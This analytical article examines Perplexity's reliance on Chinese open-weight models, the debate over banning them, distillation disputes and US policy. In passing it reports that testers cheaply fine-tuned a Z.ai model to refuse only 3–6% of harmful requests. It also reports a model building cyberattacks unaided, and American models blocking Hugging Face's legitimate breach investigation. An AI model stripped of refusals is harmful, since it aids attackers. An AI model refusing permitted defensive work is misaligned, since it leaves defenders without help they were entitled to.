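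The speeds also allow a rough estimate of cost. Sixty-four chips handling 32 requests each produce about 65,500 tokens a second with fabric-lib and 10,000 with the earlier software. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, a million tokens would cost $0.54 with fabric-lib and $3.54 with the earlier software. DeepSeek's API charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1 output. Real costs would be higher, because this estimate leaves out idle hours and prompt processing, and the newer chips in Amazon's servers probably rent for more. Even so, fabric-lib could plausibly have come close to DeepSeek's price on Amazon's machines, which the earlier software could not have done.

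Fabric-lib also helps with the long prompts that search produces, which contain whole web pages. It lets one group of chips process the prompt and pass the intermediate results to another group, which generates the answer, so that a long prompt doesn't delay answers already in progress. With Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a prompt of 128,000 tokens, this arrangement increased the wait for the first token by only 2%, from 16.7 to 17.1 seconds.

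In reinforcement learning, some chips adjust a model's weights while others run the model to produce new attempts, and the second group needs the updated weights after every step. Earlier systems sent them all through a single chip, which took 10 to 100 seconds for models about the size of Kimi K2. With fabric-lib, each training chip sends its share directly to the chips that need it. In the paper's K2 test, copying all the weights from 256 chips to 128 took 1.2 seconds. By October 2025 Perplexity had tools for the post-training that Srinivas had talked about in July, although the paper describes no finished Kimi model.

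Newer hardware removes part of the problem. According to PulseAugur's summary, *Perplexity research shows NVIDIA GB200 excels at LLM inference*, Perplexity served Qwen3-235B with shorter delays and higher output on racks that join 72 NVIDIA chips than on earlier machines. Licker and colleagues expect the fast links inside such racks to take over the exchanges between experts. In March 2026 Perplexity also made an agreement with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips.

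### The Chinese models that Perplexity chooses

Users can pick Kimi K2.6 from a menu, but since at least April 2026, many who don't pick a model have also been getting one with Chinese origins. On 22 April, Srinivas (2026) announced that Perplexity had post-trained a model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. It ran on Perplexity's own platform and was already handling "a significant chunk" of daily traffic. He wanted it to handle all default traffic soon.

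Perplexity explained the training in posts collected by PulseAugur. It first fine-tuned Qwen to follow instructions, respect guardrails and keep its language consistent. It then used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, to make searches more accurate and tool use more efficient. Perplexity had previously used one model to decide which tools to call and another to summarise what they returned, but the new model does both.

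Srinivas described the result as Pareto-optimal on accuracy and cost, meaning that no alternative in the comparison was both cheaper and more accurate, though a more expensive model could still be more accurate. Perplexity's narrower claim is that its Qwen models match or beat OpenAI's GPT models on factuality at a lower cost. That is a good reason to switch for a company that answers a large number of questions, many of them simple.

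None of the training goals in those posts concerns political censorship, which R1 1776 was made specifically to remove. Perplexity may have tested for it privately, but a published test would be more useful here than it was for R1, because a default model reaches people who never chose to use a Chinese one.

Perplexity also uses Chinese models in its agents. Its main agent product, Perplexity Computer, divides each job among many models. According to VentureBeat, it launched with 19, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 coordinating and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI doing much of the rest. NeuronFeed reports that Perplexity later previewed a system built around GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Cheaper models do most of the work in that system, which calls a stronger one only when necessary. Srinivas told CNBC that "the model alone is no longer the product". Users of such a system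 may not know which model did what.

On 25 August 2026 Perplexity announced Portable Computer, a version of the agent that runs on the user's own machine. Sina's *硅谷AI独角兽转投阿里千问* (2026) identifies its model as Qwen3.8-27B and describes it running on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. The model does not need a data centre because its 27 billion parameters take up 27 gigabytes at one byte each, compared with 671 gigabytes for R1. If the agent handles a doctor's letter entirely on that machine, the letter reaches neither Alibaba nor Perplexity. However, Sina's *Perplexity AI推出Portable Computer本地智能体应用* (2026) notes that the agent uses cloud computing when a task requires it, and the letter may then leave the machine.

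## Srinivas's argument about Chinese open models and the replies to it

Private American companies may legally use Chinese models, but some people in Washington want to stop them. Before Perplexity offered R1, Srinivas gave Deirdre Bosa a long interview in which he argued against concentrating on bans. CNBC published it on 24 January 2025 with her report *How China's New AI Model DeepSeek Is Threatening U.S. Dominance*. They mostly discussed DeepSeek-V3. Srinivas spoke of a DeepSeek reasoning model as still to come, so they presumably recorded the interview before R1 came out on 20 January.

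Srinivas thought the US ban on China buying the most advanced chips had pushed DeepSeek to find cheaper ways of training, so the attempt to hold China back had failed. He saw a greater danger in American developers building on a Chinese model because it was the best open one. He told Bosa that developers always move to open software once it catches up with closed software, and that China would then "own the mindshare, the ecosystem". A company that runs the weights on its own computers still controls the model, but the model's developer can change the licence later. He concluded that America should build better open models and not "focus all our energy on banning them", which did not rule out some restrictions, though he proposed none.

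### Did a shortage of chips make Chinese labs efficient?

Srinivas cited the training of V3 as evidence. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months, which comes to roughly $5.6 million at $2 per chip per hour. He particularly admired DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic, which can make training unstable. In its technical report, DeepSeek excludes the cost of earlier research and failed experiments from the total, which makes the figure less astonishing than it sounds.

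DeepSeek may also have had more chips than this suggests. According to HSToday, a House committee said in April 2025 that the company had reportedly used tens of thousands of US-restricted chips. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026), also mentions Chinese labs getting around the export controls, and adds that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. But Chinese labs have also become more efficient. Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did, partly because it uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Some of this improvement is probably due to scarcity, and much of the rest to good engineers with a target to aim at.

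The chip controls may also have encouraged the openness that worried Srinivas, an effect he did not mention. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Krywko, thinks limited computing power makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese labs, since other companies can then run the model on their own machines.

Srinivas went too far when he told Bosa that efforts to stop China catching up "didn't even matter". Chinese labs had been using advanced NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad without importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a US rule aimed at this practice. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown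 threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to advanced chips abroad.

Interconnects estimated in July 2026 that the best Chinese model was three to five months behind the best American ones. If a new Kimi model is four months behind when it comes out, its users will be ten months behind by the time a successor arrives six months later, or sixteen months behind if the successor takes a year. If Moonshot released new models that slowly, American companies would have less reason to wait for them.

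### The dispute over copying

A less flattering explanation for the low cost of Chinese models is that their developers copied American ones through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 when it trained the smaller Llama-based model that Perplexity later retrained. Distillation becomes contentious when the strong model belongs to someone else, because the American labs forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

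On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Srinivas disagreed on X, calling it a misconception that China "just cloned" OpenAI's outputs. He pointed out that DeepSeek had trained an experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which looked like evidence of distillation, but Srinivas had already told Bosa that the internet is full of text written by ChatGPT and that a model trained on the internet will absorb some of it.

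Both men could have been right. Copying is a poor explanation for how much that experimental model improved at mathematics during its training. But the training started from V3-Base, and the improvement does not show where V3-Base's data came from.

Evidence of copying has grown since. The April 2025 House report called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. By 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all reported distillation attacks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. These companies have an interest in the matter, but the US government has now backed them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA assessed that six leading Chinese developers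 had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

None of this measures how much the copying helped. According to Interconnects, it contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, and Chan, in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), argues that K3 is too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it. K3 also beat them on one coding leaderboard. That is suggestive but not conclusive, since a distilled model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Srinivas was right to reject "just cloned", but it would now be hard to argue that Chinese labs did no large-scale copying.

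Copying also makes Srinivas's advice to outcompete China harder to follow. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) puts American companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $700 billion this year and argues that theft undermines the investment. Staying ahead becomes expensive if a rival can train on each American advance within months. But the remedy is to catch the fraudulent accounts that collect American models' answers, and stopping Perplexity from running Kimi would do little about those accounts.

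### Do developers follow the best open model?

American developers have moved towards Chinese models, much as Srinivas feared. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. Chinese open-weight models' share of the tokens American firms used there rose from under 10% at the start of 2025 to over 60% in July 2026, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. This probably overstates the shift in the whole market, because OpenRouter's users are comparing models and its figures leave out what large companies use through direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic.

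Srinivas expected developers to move to open models once these had caught up, but many moved earlier because the models were cheap and good enough. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compares paying for the best models in ordinary work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. He thinks cheaper models are good enough for many routine jobs, at as little as a fiftieth of the cost. If price draws developers, even the best American open model would also have to be cheap to win them back.

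It is less clear that China gains control of an ecosystem this way. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By March 2026 developers had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. This gives Alibaba influence over which tools people write and which designs they study, but it doesn't necessarily make them dependent. The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Replacing one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Perplexity itself has moved from R1 to Kimi and Qwen in little more than a year.

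### Who controls a downloaded model?

Srinivas told Bosa that it doesn't matter whether an open model is Chinese, in the sense that whoever runs it has full control. The operator does control the servers, the data and the decision to switch the model off, but has less control over what the model writes. R1's censorship and the politically triggered faults in the code it writes came with the weights. An operator can retrain the model, but has to know what to look for. Perplexity had full control of R1 1776 and still seems to have served developers a censored copy of the smaller version for weeks.

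Open weights also give control to people with worse intentions. Bot Mutiny reports that testers spent an estimated $4,400 to make Z.ai's newest open-weight model refuse only 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from about 95%. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, and Z.ai can't take back downloaded copies.

His argument about licences was stronger. R1's MIT licence still covers Perplexity's copies, but developers can set stricter terms for new models, and some have. Moonshot already required large products to display Kimi K2's name. In the foreword to their November 2026 report, the chairmen of two House committees note that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). However, Xi Jinping publicly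 committed China to open-source AI in July, though companies that rely on Chinese models still face the risk that he will change his mind.

### The forecast about Meta

Srinivas argued that to outcompete China, America needed a company willing to give away a better model. He expected Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, to do this. He predicted that it would beat DeepSeek-V3 and release the result as "Llama 4 or 3 point something".

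Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd*, described the larger of the two models, Maverick, as comparable to the latest V3 on reasoning and coding. DeepSeek had improved V3 in March, so by Meta's account Maverick probably beat the version that Srinivas had in mind. This mattered little, because DeepSeek had already released R1, and developers' use of Chinese models kept growing.

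Meta then kept its strongest models closed. When Interconnects ranked the leading developers by their best model in July 2026, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 was sixth, behind two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Meta also has a newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists it among the American offerings, alongside Nemotron from NVIDIA and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines. But the House report found that the best American open-weight model was tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

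Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. Amazon had released Ergo as an American alternative on 1 December. The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo may be cheap enough to attract companies that don't need the best model, but nearly two years after the interview, Srinivas's better American open model has not arrived.

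Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, explains this convincingly. An American lab earns its money by selling access to its model. If it publishes the weights, any hosting company can sell the same thing without paying to train it. Chinese labs lose less revenue by publishing because they earn less at home and many Western companies won't buy from them directly. Srinivas called outcompeting China "the American way of doing things", but he did not explain who would pay for it.

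### The House chairmen's case

The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published their report on 20 November 2026. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. For example, Anysphere, which owns the popular coding tool Cursor, built its model Composer 2 on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned of this only after an outside developer worked it out.

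The report's case studies are Anysphere, DoorDash and Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer support. Perplexity is not one of them, and the chairmen's foreword, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) and Bot Mutiny do not mention it. But the chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and Perplexity, whose default model is built on Qwen, would fit well among them. The committees partly agree with Srinivas about data. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

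The chairmen's most alarming evidence concerns hacking. They cite an American developer's report in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release. They also cite break-ins that autumn at several large South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

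This is a serious argument against publishing such weights, but a weak one for stopping American companies from using them, because criminals can download the model whatever Congress decides. Defenders may also need such models. According to Foundation Capital, when Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, was investigating a break-in, American models blocked parts of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to a Chinese model on its own machines. The risks that do come from American companies using these models are slanted answers, insecure code and dependence on a foreign supplier.

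The report's 12 recommendations mostly address those dangers. They stop well short of a general ban, and Srinivas could agree with much of what they propose. The chairmen would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow procedure for waivers. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and systematic testing. Their first group of proposals is about building American open-weight models, and they have asked President Trump to give those models' developers access to federal computing resources.

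A ban on Chinese models has been closer at other times. Interconnects quotes an Axios report that the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Such a rule would have applied directly to Perplexity. A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, described a milder idea that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure seems sensible because it would tell Perplexity's users what the default model is built on without taking any model away.

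### Build, don't ban

By the summer of 2026 Srinivas's position had many supporters. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which drew more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a ban on open weights but wanted chip controls, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released. Foundation Capital thinks these demands come close to a ban. That seems unfair, at least as a description of the chip controls and the action against distillation, since neither stops anyone from publishing a model.

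A ban would force companies to take working models out of their products and pay more for replacements, without giving America a single extra open model. Foundation Capital proposes spending $10 billion a year for five years on ten university-led projects. At $1 billion a year each, these could not match the largest labs, but they might produce models that are good and cheap enough for most businesses. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a more modest bill in Congress to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

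Most of the people making this case would profit from it. NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run AI models, and Foundation Capital invests in start-ups that need cheap models. Srinivas acknowledged his own interest, telling Bosa that "we benefit a lot from model commoditization". Perplexity answers many questions for free, so it gains when models become cheap and interchangeable. He also told her that Perplexity was already beginning to use DeepSeek's model to save money, and mentioned DeepSeek's API and self-hosting as possible routes. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and his warning about dependence on China was, if anything, inconvenient for a company about to sell access to R1.

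He has since moved away from that warning in practice. In January 2025 he said that Perplexity had chosen not to train models because it could not hope to catch up, and that DeepSeek's success left American companies, "including ourselves", with no excuse for not trying. Perplexity did start training models, but from Chinese weights, first R1 and later Qwen, as he had worried American developers would.

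His emphasis has also changed. In July 2026 he told CNBC that the real product was becoming the system that chooses a model for each task, according to the summary of the interview in *The AI race is shifting from bigger models to cheaper, smarter systems* (2026). If models are interchangeable, it matters less who makes the best open one, because a company can switch when a better one is released. This is a reasonable answer to his earlier fear about ecosystems, provided that someone outside China makes the replacement.
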